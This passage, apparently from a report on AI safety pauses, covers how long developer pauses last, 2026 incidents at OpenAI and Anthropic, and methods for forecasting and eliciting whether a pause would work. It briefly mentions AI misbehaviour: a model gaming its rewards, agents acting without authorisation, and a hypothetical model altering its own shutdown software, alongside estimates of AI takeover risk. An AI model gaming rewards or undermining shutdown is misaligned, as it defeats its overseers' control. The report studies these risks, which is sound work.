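Suppose each week of a pause carries a 10% chance that pressure forces the developer to restart. The pause would have an 81% chance of lasting two weeks, but only about a 25% chance of lasting 13 weeks, roughly the 90 days in the developer's policy. Several successful two-week pauses would be unsurprising even if most 90-day pauses would fail.

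Some purposes would require far more than 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require international coordination. Amodei disagrees about the need to stop and believes developers can build AI safely if they slow down enough. Short pauses by individual companies can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much research remains.

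The length of the wait already seems to be a problem. Amodei recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

The August pause provides some evidence about whether a developer will pause under commercial pressure. According to 刘, investors were disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing far more slowly than Anthropic's, and OpenAI paused anyway. But Anthropic was holding back some of its own training at about the same time, after its own incidents, so neither company slowed down while the other continued at full speed. A failure that affects only one developer would be a harder test, and Anthropic's written commitment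 to delay would not cover that case if the company had no significant lead.

OpenAI's response to its Astra model is the best evidence that a company will act without clear proof of danger. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The trigger was a lack of evidence that the model was safe. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

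However, the decision came less than three weeks after OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack, when a warning about cyberattacks was unusually easy to take seriously. OpenAI also let Astra work continue where that work met the new security rules, and by 1 September it considered the model's safeguards sufficient for release. People may react differently to weak evidence when there has been no recent attack. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use too long.

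The record also leaves out most of the occasions when a company should have stopped and didn't. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though many of those cases may have been too minor to justify a pause. Suppose a company needs to stop on 40 occasions. Ten are public or obvious, and it stops on eight of them. The other 30 are hidden or disputed, and it stops on three. Counting only the public or obvious occasions would suggest that it stops 80% of the time, when the true figure is 27.5%.

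Even the recorded pauses are hard for outsiders to check. 刘 reports that some readers of OpenAI's August announcement wondered whether a company could use a safety pause to explain away a disappointing training run. Tech Trenches, otherwise a critic of Anthropic, gives one reason to believe Anthropic's delay was real. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

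### Whether the incidents made stopping easier

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and later events give some support to the idea of right-way risk. By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI. Altman supported Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in November for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable ways to control them exist. Exame reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to stop training more advanced models.

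The order of these events doesn't prove that the incidents caused the change. Anthropic had discarded three days of training in February after a model began to game its rewards. In the spring, it froze changes to its training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps came before anyone knew about the July incidents, so the company may have been growing more cautious as its models became more capable. Calling for everyone to slow down is also easier for an executive than stopping alone, because the proposal would bind rivals too.

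The clearest evidence of a direct effect is Anthropic's review of its own tests. OpenAI's disclosure of its accident prompted the review, which began within two days and found the same kind of problem. This benefit depends on quick disclosure. If OpenAI had disclosed the accident as slowly as it notified the Australian authorities, the benefit would have come about three months later.

A wider stop did not gain political support. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, even as leading executives urged caution. His administration did agree with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei also notes that the White House accord with AI companies encouraged steps similar to his proposal for placing independent evaluators inside the companies. These measures could help people learn about an emergency sooner, but they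 don't give anyone the power to stop a training run. Altman's support for slowing down also helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

The incidents may therefore have made it easier to justify a short pause by one company, but not much easier to justify a government-ordered shutdown or an international halt. A more harmful incident might change that. The president's response to an attack that hurt nobody is weak evidence of what he would do after an accident that killed people.

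## Conditional forecasts and prediction markets

The pauses of 2026 lasted a few weeks, and none took a model away from paying customers. To judge whether a longer pause would work in a worse emergency, the developer has to ask people for forecasts. A *conditional forecast* is an estimate of how likely one event is if another occurs, such as how likely a shutdown is to finish on time if the model has exceeded its scope.

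### Writing the question

Nobody can score an answer to "Would our pause work in an emergency?", because people could disagree afterwards about whether there was an emergency and whether the pause worked. A usable question needs a trigger that an outsider can check, a measure of feasibility, a deadline and a named judge. It also needs a second question with the same measure for the case where the trigger doesn't occur.

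The partner is harder to write, because developers rarely pause when nothing is wrong. If it asked whether the developer would pause in a quiet year, a low answer would show only that there was no reason to. The developer can avoid this by agreeing to one real shutdown during the year whatever happens, on the order of an outside evaluator:

The emergency question is, "If the evaluator reports before 1 December 2027 that the newest model exceeded its scope in more than 2% of 500 tasks, will all work covered by the pause policy stop within 12 hours of the order the evaluator gives the day after the report?" The quiet-year question is, "If the evaluator makes no such report, will all that work stop within 12 hours of an order the evaluator gives on a random day in December 2027?"

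Suppose a forecaster answers 0.45 to the emergency question and 0.85 to the quiet-year question, and gives the trigger a 5% chance. Average feasibility is then 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.83, which doesn't show that the shutdown is nearly four times as likely to fail in an emergency as in a quiet year. The gap of 40 percentage points between the two answers is the forecaster's estimate of wrong-way risk. If the emergency answer were higher than the quiet-year answer, the gap would indicate right-way risk.

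A second forecaster might answer 0.45 and 0.50. The two forecasters agree about emergencies but would recommend different repairs. The first would look for something that the model's failure damages, while the second would look for faults that exist in any week.

This pair covers only the engineers' part of the chain, because the evaluator gives the order and the trigger has already fired. To include hidden failures and slow decisions, the developer could add a question with a later condition. For example, if an investigation published by the end of 2028 finds that the model exceeded its scope in 2027, did the developer stop it within 48 hours of the first breach? The answer would take another year, and the question would still miss any failure that nobody discovers.

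A badly chosen trigger can also exclude the cases that matter most. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), includes a question about whether developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI by 2050, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has shown power-seeking behaviour. Such an attempt is a reasonable warning sign, but using it as the condition for a question about a pause would leave out every emergency in which nobody tried to stop the AI.

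### Scoring questions that may never count

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A conditional forecast gets a score only if its condition occurs. If a developer asks 40 conditional questions and each condition has a 5% chance of occurring, it will get two scored forecasts on average. If the conditions are independent, there is a 13% chance that it gets none. If they share a cause, it will probably get none in most years and several at once in a bad year.

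Two scored answers are weak evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose shutdowns work in 30% of emergencies, one forecaster always says 0.3 and another always says 0.7. After two scored answers, the better forecaster is ahead 49% of the time, tied 42% and behind 9%. About 38 of the 40 quiet-year questions produce a score, so a forecaster could build an excellent record without knowing much about emergencies.

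Prediction markets have the same problem. In a conditional market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and they get their money back if the condition isn't met. If the condition is a trigger with a 5% chance of occurring, a trader who spends a week studying the shutdown system has a 95% chance of earning nothing from the work.

*Conditional Markets*, by the economist Robin Hanson, shows how to derive a conditional probability from the prices of contracts on joint events. If a contract that pays $1 when the trigger occurs costs 5 cents, and one that pays $1 when the trigger occurs and the shutdown works costs 2 cents, the implied conditional feasibility is 2/5, or 0.4. As before, this divides P(N and F) by P(N), with the trigger in place of need. But the result is imprecise when prices are small. If traders round to the nearest cent, the 2-cent price could represent anything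 from 1.5 to 2.5 cents, so conditional feasibility could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 even if the 5-cent price is exact.

### Getting more answers

The developer can use a milder trigger to get more scored answers. If the model exceeds its scope in more than 0.5% of tasks during 30% of test periods, 40 questions would produce about 12 scored answers. But a shutdown after a mild breach is more like a shutdown in a quiet week than one in an emergency. Forecasters could answer the same question for rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%. If their answers fall slowly and then drop from 0.75 to 0.45 between 1% and 2%, the developer should ask what they expect to change between those rates. Scores from the milder cases can't confirm that the drop is real.

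Another option is to forecast the outcome of an event that will happen soon anyway, such as whether engineers will finish the next drill within 12 hours without their normal tools. These forecasts can all be scored within months. But each covers only one condition that the pause depends on, and a forecaster who judges each condition well may still misjudge how often the conditions fail together.

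Automation can reduce the work of writing and resolving forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI research agents to write 1,499 varied questions about real events and to determine the answers several months later. A similar system could produce many questions about AI incidents across the industry. It can't make rare triggers occur, though. If each of 1,499 questions depended on a trigger with a 5% chance of occurring, only about 75 answers could be scored.

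*Improving judgments of existential risk* describes *reciprocal scoring*, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements. This method can be used when a condition may never occur, because forecasters get a result within days. It gives them a reason to think carefully, but it also rewards them for sharing a mistake. If everyone wrongly assumes that customers would accept an older model, the person who best predicts the group's answer will make the same assumption.

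The developer can also check whether one person's answers are consistent, without waiting for any event. It can ask for P(N), P(F|N) and P(N and F) on different days, mixed with other questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.05 for need, 0.4 for feasibility given need, and 0.04 for both. The first two imply a joint probability of 0.02, half the third answer. Discussing the difference may reveal that the forecaster pictured an ordinary pause when estimating the joint probability. If so, 0.4 is probably the better estimate of feasibility given need.

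The same check is easy to run on a language model. The developer can put each question to the model in a separate session, so that it can't see its earlier answers, and repeat this for many fallbacks and several wordings. P(N and F) can't exceed P(N), so if the model's estimates often break this rule, its forecasts are too unreliable to use. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that they are reliable. A forecaster who gives P(N) = 0.05, P(F | N) = 0.9 and P(N and F) = 0.045 is consistent even if the shutdown works in only 10% of emergencies.

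### What a pause would cause

"If the trigger fires, will a rival be within three months of us?" is a plain conditional forecast. The forecaster imagines the worlds where the trigger fires and estimates what share of them have a close rival. To answer "If we then paused, would the pause contain the model?", the forecaster must also estimate what the pause would cause. Looking at the cases where executives do pause can give the wrong answer, because executives choose when to pause.

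These invented numbers cover 100 emergencies, half mild and half severe. They show how often the model would be contained with and without a pause, and how often executives order a pause.

| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of containment with a pause | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of containment without a pause | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Emergencies in which executives pause | 10 | 40 | 50 |

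A pause raises the chance of containment by 20 percentage points in both mild and severe emergencies, but executives mostly pause in severe ones. Of the 50 emergencies with a pause, 21 end in containment (9 mild and 12 severe), or 42%. Of the 50 without a pause, 29 end in containment (28 mild and 1 severe), or 58%. Perfectly accurate conditional markets would therefore price containment at 42 cents given a pause and 58 cents given no pause. Anyone who used those prices to decide whether to pause would wrongly conclude that pausing makes containment less likely.

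The bias can go the other way too. If executives paused only when engineers were confident that pausing would work, the prices would make it look better than it is.

### The dispute over decision markets

Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to advise on decisions, and he calls the use of such markets in government *futarchy*. A company's board could compare the predicted share price if it dismisses the chief executive with the predicted price if it doesn't. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices give P(A|B), the probability of A when people observe B, whereas a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if somebody brings B about.

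Dynomight compares the prices to statistics about vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself might reduce the risk only a little.

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't work either, even though executives' private knowledge would then no longer matter. Dynomight's example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders can buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. The coin with the higher contract price is flipped, and traders in the other market get their money back.

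Traders may pay more for coin B even though coin A is the better choice. If someone discovers before the market closes that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the coin will be flipped and its holders will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and its holders will get a refund.

So8res, a commenter on Dynomight's post, replied that this reasoning works only for traders whose bids don't decide the outcome. Someone who pushes B's price above A's can't assume that others have found good news about B, and should sell if they haven't. Dynomight agreed that a trader who knew they were making the final bid would have a reason to bid honestly, but doubted that this would make the market as a whole reliable.

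Bolton Bailey then actually ran the two-coin market, and revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. According to Dynomight, traders at first priced coin B far above coin A, as predicted. But by the close, the prices reflected what each coin would do.

Dynomight responded with a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal coin B's nature. The revelation therefore comes first half the time. If traders keep B's price above A's until they learn otherwise, a fair price *p* for a contract on B satisfies

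p = 0.5 × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × p) + 0.5 × 0.59

The first half of the formula covers the case where there is a revelation, after which the contract either pays $1 or refunds its price. The second half covers the case where the market closes without a revelation, and coin B is flipped with a 59% chance of landing heads. The solution is about 74 cents, well above the 60 cents for coin A.

Choosing a 59% coin over a 60% coin is a small error, but the same bias can produce larger ones. If coin B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, the same calculation would give a price of 62 cents, and the market would still choose it over the 60% coin whenever it closed with B's type unknown. So8res's reply doesn't remove the bias in this version, because a trader who bids B's price above the other coin's may still get a refund when news arrives later.

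In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both versions produce badly biased prices, which it would be a mistake to take at face value. But he attributes the bias to a sequence in which traders set a price, new information appears, and then someone decides. He thinks organisations can usually avoid that sequence. They can announce a decision just before making it and allow people with inside information to trade. If they don't know when they will decide, they can run a market before each possible decision with "wait" as one of the options.

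The table of emergencies shows how one of these remedies would work. Executives knew whether an emergency was severe, but the forecasters didn't. If they had known, they would have given 90% with a pause and 70% without one for mild emergencies, and 30% and 10% for severe ones, correctly favouring a pause in both cases. Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* says that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that isn't reflected in the prices.

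Random decisions also remove the bias. If the developer tossed a coin in every emergency, it would pause in equal shares of the mild and severe ones, and the prices would be the correct 60 cents for "pause" and 40 cents for "no pause". But the developer would lose about one chance to contain its model for every five emergencies in which the coin prevented a pause. Hanson suggests a less harmful version, in which an organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. A reader objected that the market would also need to be conditional on the decision being random. That objection applies here, because cancelling 5% of the pauses at random would lower the "no pause" price only from 58 to about 56 cents.

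A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by committing to the action in advance. In the pair of questions about a shutdown, the evaluator orders the shutdown the day after the trigger regardless of what executives think, so forecasters can't infer from the order how bad the emergency is. If the developer won't commit, it can ask about facts that are settled before anyone decides whether to act, such as whether the model has access to the shutdown software, and estimate the effect of a pause separately. Dynomight also thinks people should use conditional markets more, provided they are as suspicious of the prices as they would be of other observational statistics.

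### Conditional trees for AI risk

Before asking for a conditional forecast, a team has to decide which conditions are worth asking about. McCaslin and colleagues developed a method for this, *conditional trees*. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good forecasting records. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate.

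The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with checkable answers. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of extinction risk. From this, the researchers calculated each question's *value of information*, which is high only if the answer is likely to change a forecast by a lot. A question about an event that would greatly change someone's view still has a low value if the event almost certainly won't happen.

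The researchers compared 13 questions from their interviews with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

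The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. In that scenario, both the primary plan and the fallback fail, so the superforecasters apparently expected to learn more from this combination than from popular questions about AI progress.

These results show what eight people expected to find informative. Nobody yet knows whether they would change their minds as predicted, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking as questions begin to resolve in 2030. The forecasters made many of their estimates very quickly. The experts were all highly concerned about AI, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical.

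Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series that opened that August, lets the public forecast extinction, four of the most informative earlier events, and extinction with and without each of those events. The series runs until 2100, so for decades only forecasts of the four earlier events can be scored. If extinction occurs, there will probably be no one left to score the other forecasts.

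A developer could use a much smaller tree to test its pause. It would replace extinction with "the pause fails to contain the model" and ask each executive what they could learn within six months that would change their estimate. Their answers may differ sharply. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another FRI project, which found that sceptics would respond most to demonstrations of harmful AI and the development of lethal technologies, while people already concerned would respond most to progress in alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If a head of sales and a head of safety differ in the same way, a failed alignment test might persuade only one of them to accept a pause, and the developer would do better to find that out before the test.

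*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another use for such trees, in which one person keeps the structure of someone else's reasoning but puts in their own probabilities. If the head of sales fills in the head of safety's tree and reaches a different conclusion, the two can see which probabilities they disagree about. If the head of sales can't fill it in without adding a branch, such as customers leaving permanently, they also disagree about the tree's structure.

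### Published estimates for AI plans

Some researchers have published conditional estimates for AI safety plans. These are personal judgements, and nobody can score most of them for years. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five plans, each requiring less political will than the one before.

| Plan | Who supports safety work | Time or resources available |
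|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of lead |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of an AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concludes that people should focus on improving Plans C and D. An improvement to a plan is worth more when the political conditions for that plan are likely and the remaining risk under that plan is high.

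The difference between 7% and 75% doesn't measure the benefit of persuading governments to adopt Plan A. Governments willing to cooperate for 10 years might also be more competent in other ways, which would make the plan look more effective than it is. Or they might be cooperating because a serious accident had shown that AI was harder to control than people thought, in which case the comparison would understate the plan's effect.

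The AI Futures Project has made similar estimates for Plan A, the US-China slowdown in *AI 2040*. Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, and its other plans roughly follow his lettering. For example, Plan C in both has the leading company use some of its lead for safety work. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Daniel Kokotajlo's July 2026 interview, the authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe.

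The estimates vary with the date and the exact condition. In *What Is AI 2040?*, a company blog post updated in October, Hamamoto (2026) reports that five of the authors put the chance that Plan A happens at 3% to 15%. The same five give racing ahead at nearly full speed a 25% to 50% chance, and each considers it the most likely path. Hamamoto also reports that individual authors give Plan A a 70% to 81% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. The remaining risk of 19% to 30% is higher than Kokotajlo's 15%, but the estimates may not refer to the same event. Some assume that governments attempt the plan from early 2029, and an attempt can break down.

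The 5% to 20% estimate covers all futures, but anyone relying on an international slowdown as a fallback needs the chance that governments would agree to one after other safety measures had failed. A frightening accident might raise that chance, but the overall estimate limits how far. Suppose the overall chance is 20% and other measures fail in 60% of futures. Even if every agreement happened in those futures, governments would reach one in only a third of the cases where it was needed. If other measures failed in only 20% of futures, the same overall chance could mean an agreement in every case where it was needed, or in none. A forecaster could narrow this range by estimating how likely the United States and China are to sign an agreement within a year of a specified accident, and in a year without such an accident.

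## Eliciting the joint distribution from experts

By now the developer has a list of ways its pause could fail, records of exercises, drill times and some forecasts. It still has to use judgement to turn these into a probability that the pause would work when needed. *Elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting such judgements from experts.

Some of the experts have to answer a question about both the model exceeding its scope and a pause working. If the safety team estimates only how likely the first event is, and the engineers only the second, each team answers the question it knows best, but nobody considers the two events together. As the earlier bounds showed, conditional feasibility can remain unknown even when both estimates are accurate.

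### Ways of asking about dependence

In the earlier table of 100 futures, the developer needs a pause in 20, a pause would work in 70, and both are true in 6. An expert with those beliefs could express the dependence in several ways.

| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | If the model has exceeded its scope, how likely is a pause to work? | 0.30 |
| Joint probability | How likely is it that the model exceeds its scope and a pause would work? | 0.06 |
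| Correlation | From −1 to 1, how strongly do need and feasibility go together? | −0.44 |
| Concordance | One developer needs a pause and another doesn't. If a pause would work at only one of them, how likely is it to be the one in need? | 0.10 |
| Explained states | How likely are need and a working pause if a rival is close? And if no rival is close? | Two pairs of probabilities |

The conditional question gives the developer the number it wants, but people can answer it backwards. The chance that a developer able to pause will need to is 6/70, or about 0.09, and someone thinking quickly may give that instead of 0.30. When asked a joint question, people tend to overestimate the chance of both things happening.

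### Which questions people answer well

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods of eliciting dependence in two experiments. Asking people directly for a correlation was the most accurate method and didn't lead them into mathematical contradictions. They also found it easier than the alternatives. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, adds that conditional probability ranked fourth of the six for accuracy and among the worst for consistency. Joint probability was the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations. Concordance did reasonably well.

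Other studies disagree about how well people can judge correlation. Some researchers cited in the review found it difficult even for trained statisticians. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) reports a pilot study in which 58 students estimated how closely pairs of share prices and indices moved together. Their average error was about 0.25 with each of three methods, which included estimating the correlation directly and estimating concordance.

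The participants in these experiments were mostly students judging familiar quantities, such as height and weight or the returns on two shares. Need and feasibility, by contrast, are yes-or-no events, and need may be rare, which makes correlation a poor scale. Suppose the chance of need is 0.02 and average feasibility is 0.7. The correlation is −0.22 if a pause never works in an emergency and 0.09 if it always does, so an error of 0.1 in the correlation would change feasibility given need by about 0.32.

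Errors in correlation don't always matter so much. In Clemen and Reilly's example of an airline deciding whether to buy an aircraft, varying the correlations by 0.25 in different combinations left half of the estimates of expected profit within 7% of the original. But expected profit is an average over all futures, while conditional feasibility depends only on those in which the fallback plan is needed.

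Concordance doesn't suit fallbacks well either. Clemen and Reilly think it may be less useful for one-time events, because the expert has to imagine a second, independent copy of the situation. They think conditional probabilities work better when experts reason from causes and each variable has few possible values. One of their examples is the chance that a nuclear reactor's containment vessel fails, given which other systems have failed. A pause is much more like the reactor example than like height and weight.

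The developer should therefore ask for conditional probabilities and try to reduce the errors common in such estimates. Werner and colleagues report that in an experiment by Moskowitz and Sarin, giving people a table of joint probabilities to work with made their answers much more consistent. Training in a method also helps, as does averaging one person's answers to several kinds of question. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding methods and adding experts can both improve accuracy, though each addition helps less than the one before.

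### Three worlds with a common cause

Experts can also explain the dependence before anyone puts a number on it. Werner and colleagues describe a method for this that Arbenz and Canestraro developed for insurers. Experts list the events that could make one loss extremely large. They then estimate how likely each event is to be present when that loss is extreme, and how likely each is to make a second loss extreme too. Multiplying the two estimates for each event and adding the results gives the chance that the second loss is extreme when the first is. Arbenz and Canestraro reported that their experts, who were actuaries, found the method easy.

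For the pause, the common cause could be competition. The experts describe three worlds and estimate need and feasibility in each.

| World | Probability | Need | Feasibility | Need, and the pause works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide lead | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.0225 |
| Close race | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0450 |
| Neck and neck | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0240 |

The last column multiplies the three numbers before it. The totals are

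P(F) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64

P(N) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.235

P(N and F) = 0.0225 + 0.0450 + 0.0240 = 0.0915

P(F|N) = 0.0915 / 0.235 = 0.39

A pause would work in 64% of all futures but only 39% of those where the developer needs one. Half of all futures have a wide lead, compared with only 11% of those where the developer needs a pause. Another 38% of those futures have a close race, and the remaining 51% have a neck-and-neck race, where a pause rarely works.

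The calculation assumes that need and feasibility are independent within each world, so once the experts know how close the race is, learning that the model has exceeded its scope does not change their estimate of whether a pause would work. The assumption would be wrong if the model had altered the software that stops it, or if the failure had alarmed investors into accepting a delay. The next table shows how the result changes when the developer changes this assumption or one of the inputs.

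| Change | Average feasibility | Conditional feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| In every world, a pause is only half as likely to work when there is need as it is on average in that world | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Need raises the chance that a pause works to 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3 in the three worlds | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Feasibility with a wide lead is 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Feasibility when neck and neck is 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

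The second and third rows keep each world's average feasibility the same by changing how often a pause works when one isn't needed. Plausible departures from the independence assumption move the answer from 0.39 to anywhere between 0.19 and 0.52.

The last two rows each change one input by 0.2. Changing the input for the wide-lead world affects the average a lot but conditional feasibility very little, while changing the one for the neck-and-neck world does the opposite. Experts probably know most about pausing with a wide lead, because that is closest to normal conditions, but the developer should spend more of the experts' time on the other two worlds.

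Dividing the futures into worlds also limits how much the answer can underestimate conditional feasibility. Even if need and feasibility coincided as often as these inputs allow, conditional feasibility could be at most 0.66, whereas the same totals without the worlds would allow it to be as high as 1.

### When to use a Bayesian network

The three worlds form a small *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each effect has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Here, arrows run from competition to both need and feasibility. To drop the assumption that need and feasibility are independent within each world, the team adds an arrow from need to feasibility. It then asks the experts for six feasibility estimates instead of three, one with need and one without in each world.

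A network suits a fallback that depends on a few yes-or-no conditions whose effects the experts can explain. About 61% of the applied studies in Werner and colleagues' review used one. But the number of probabilities the experts have to provide grows quickly with the number of conditions. If four yes-or-no conditions affect whether a pause works, the experts have to provide 16 probabilities, and eight conditions require 256.

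In a shortcut called a *noisy-OR*, experts estimate how likely each cause is to defeat the pause by itself. Suppose the model's access to the shutdown software would defeat the pause with probability 0.8, a close rival with probability 0.4 and customers' dependence on the model with probability 0.3. If all three are present and act independently, the pause survives with probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084.

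Some evidence suggests that people find these questions easier to answer accurately. Zagorecki and Druzdzel had participants learn from a simulation how three causes affected an imaginary rock with anti-gravity properties. Werner and colleagues report that participants were most accurate when they judged one cause at a time, with an allowance for unlisted causes, and least accurate when they estimated the conditional probabilities directly.

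But a noisy-OR is wrong if causes make each other worse, as the loss of the lead engineer and the loss of the normal tools did in the invented drill results. If the team suspects such an interaction, it should ask the experts about the combination.

### Copulas and joint extremes

Some quantities behind a pause vary by degree, such as how many outside systems a model has reached and how many days engineers need to repair it. A network would have to divide these into categories. A *copula* is an alternative that doesn't require this.

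The experts first describe each quantity separately, for example that a repair has a 10% chance of taking more than 80 days. The team can then convert any value into a percentile, so 80 days becomes the 90th percentile. A copula is a rule for how often the percentiles of different quantities occur together, such as how often a repair in the slowest 10% follows a failure in the worst 10%. The team can change the copula without changing the experts' estimates for each quantity.

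The Gaussian copula links quantities in the same way as a joint normal distribution (bell curve). It is convenient because it needs only a correlation for each pair of quantities, but it assumes that extremes become less likely to coincide the more extreme they are. The t copula, another common choice, lets them coincide more often. This table compares the two with a correlation of 0.5, using a t copula with four degrees of freedom (a setting that controls how often extremes coincide).

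| Severity of the failure | Chance of an equally extreme repair time: Gaussian | Chance of an equally extreme repair time: t copula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

The two differ moderately in the worst 5% of failures and by a factor of about five in the worst 0.1%. A developer that chose the Gaussian copula because it matched ordinary months could badly underestimate how often its worst failures would also be the slowest to repair. Werner and colleagues cite the wide use of the Gaussian copula in finance before the last crash as an example of poor practice.

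The developer has no data on extreme failures to help it choose between copulas. It could ask the experts how often repairs would exceed their 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles when severity exceeds its own, and choose the copula that best fits their answers. But these questions are hard to answer, and most developers testing a single pause would do better with a small network. A copula is more useful in a simulation with several quantities that vary by degree.

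### Running the elicitation

Organisations that want an established procedure have several to choose from. Soares, Colson and colleagues, in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare five for decisions in healthcare. For the pause, the developer could use these steps:

1. Agree on what counts as need, what counts as a working pause, and what defines each world.
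2. Ask each expert privately for probabilities.
3. Ask for the reasons behind them.
4. Show the expert any answers that contradict each other.
5. Have the group discuss the reasons.
6. Ask everyone again, privately.
7. Combine the final answers.

The panel should include people who know the model, the shutdown system, the customers and the rivals. Seniority is a poor guide to who will forecast well. Roger Cooke, who developed a widely used elicitation method, writes in *Resources* that how well experts forecast doesn't correlate with their citations or status.

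Even ordinary words need careful definition. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale that combined words with numbers. The two experts who used it tended to read "improbable" as 5% or less, rather than around 15%. The interviewers spent about ten hours before each interview writing descriptions of the conditional probabilities they wanted.

Private answers reduce the influence of senior colleagues, as in a pre-mortem. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts gave their estimates confidentially to an independent facilitator, who kept them anonymous when presenting the results. Experts' reasons for their estimates matter as much as the numbers, because they show whether two experts who disagree are imagining the same emergency.

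Contradictions between an expert's answers are easy to miss. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a pause will be needed at 0.2 and its average feasibility at 0.7, then says that it would work 30% of the time when needed and 70% of the time when not. The last two answers imply an average of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, not 0.7, so at least one answer has to change. The facilitator could raise the 70% to 80%, but the expert might prefer to lower the average. *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023) recommends showing experts the range that their other answers allow and asking them to reconsider.

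Different ways of averaging experts' answers can give different estimates of feasibility conditional on need. Suppose one expert assigns a probability of 0.1 to need and 0.9 to feasibility, another assigns 0.5 and 0.3, and both think the two events are independent. Averaging their conditional feasibilities gives 0.6. Averaging their joint probabilities gives (0.09 + 0.15)/2 = 0.12, and dividing by the average probability of need, 0.3, gives 0.4.

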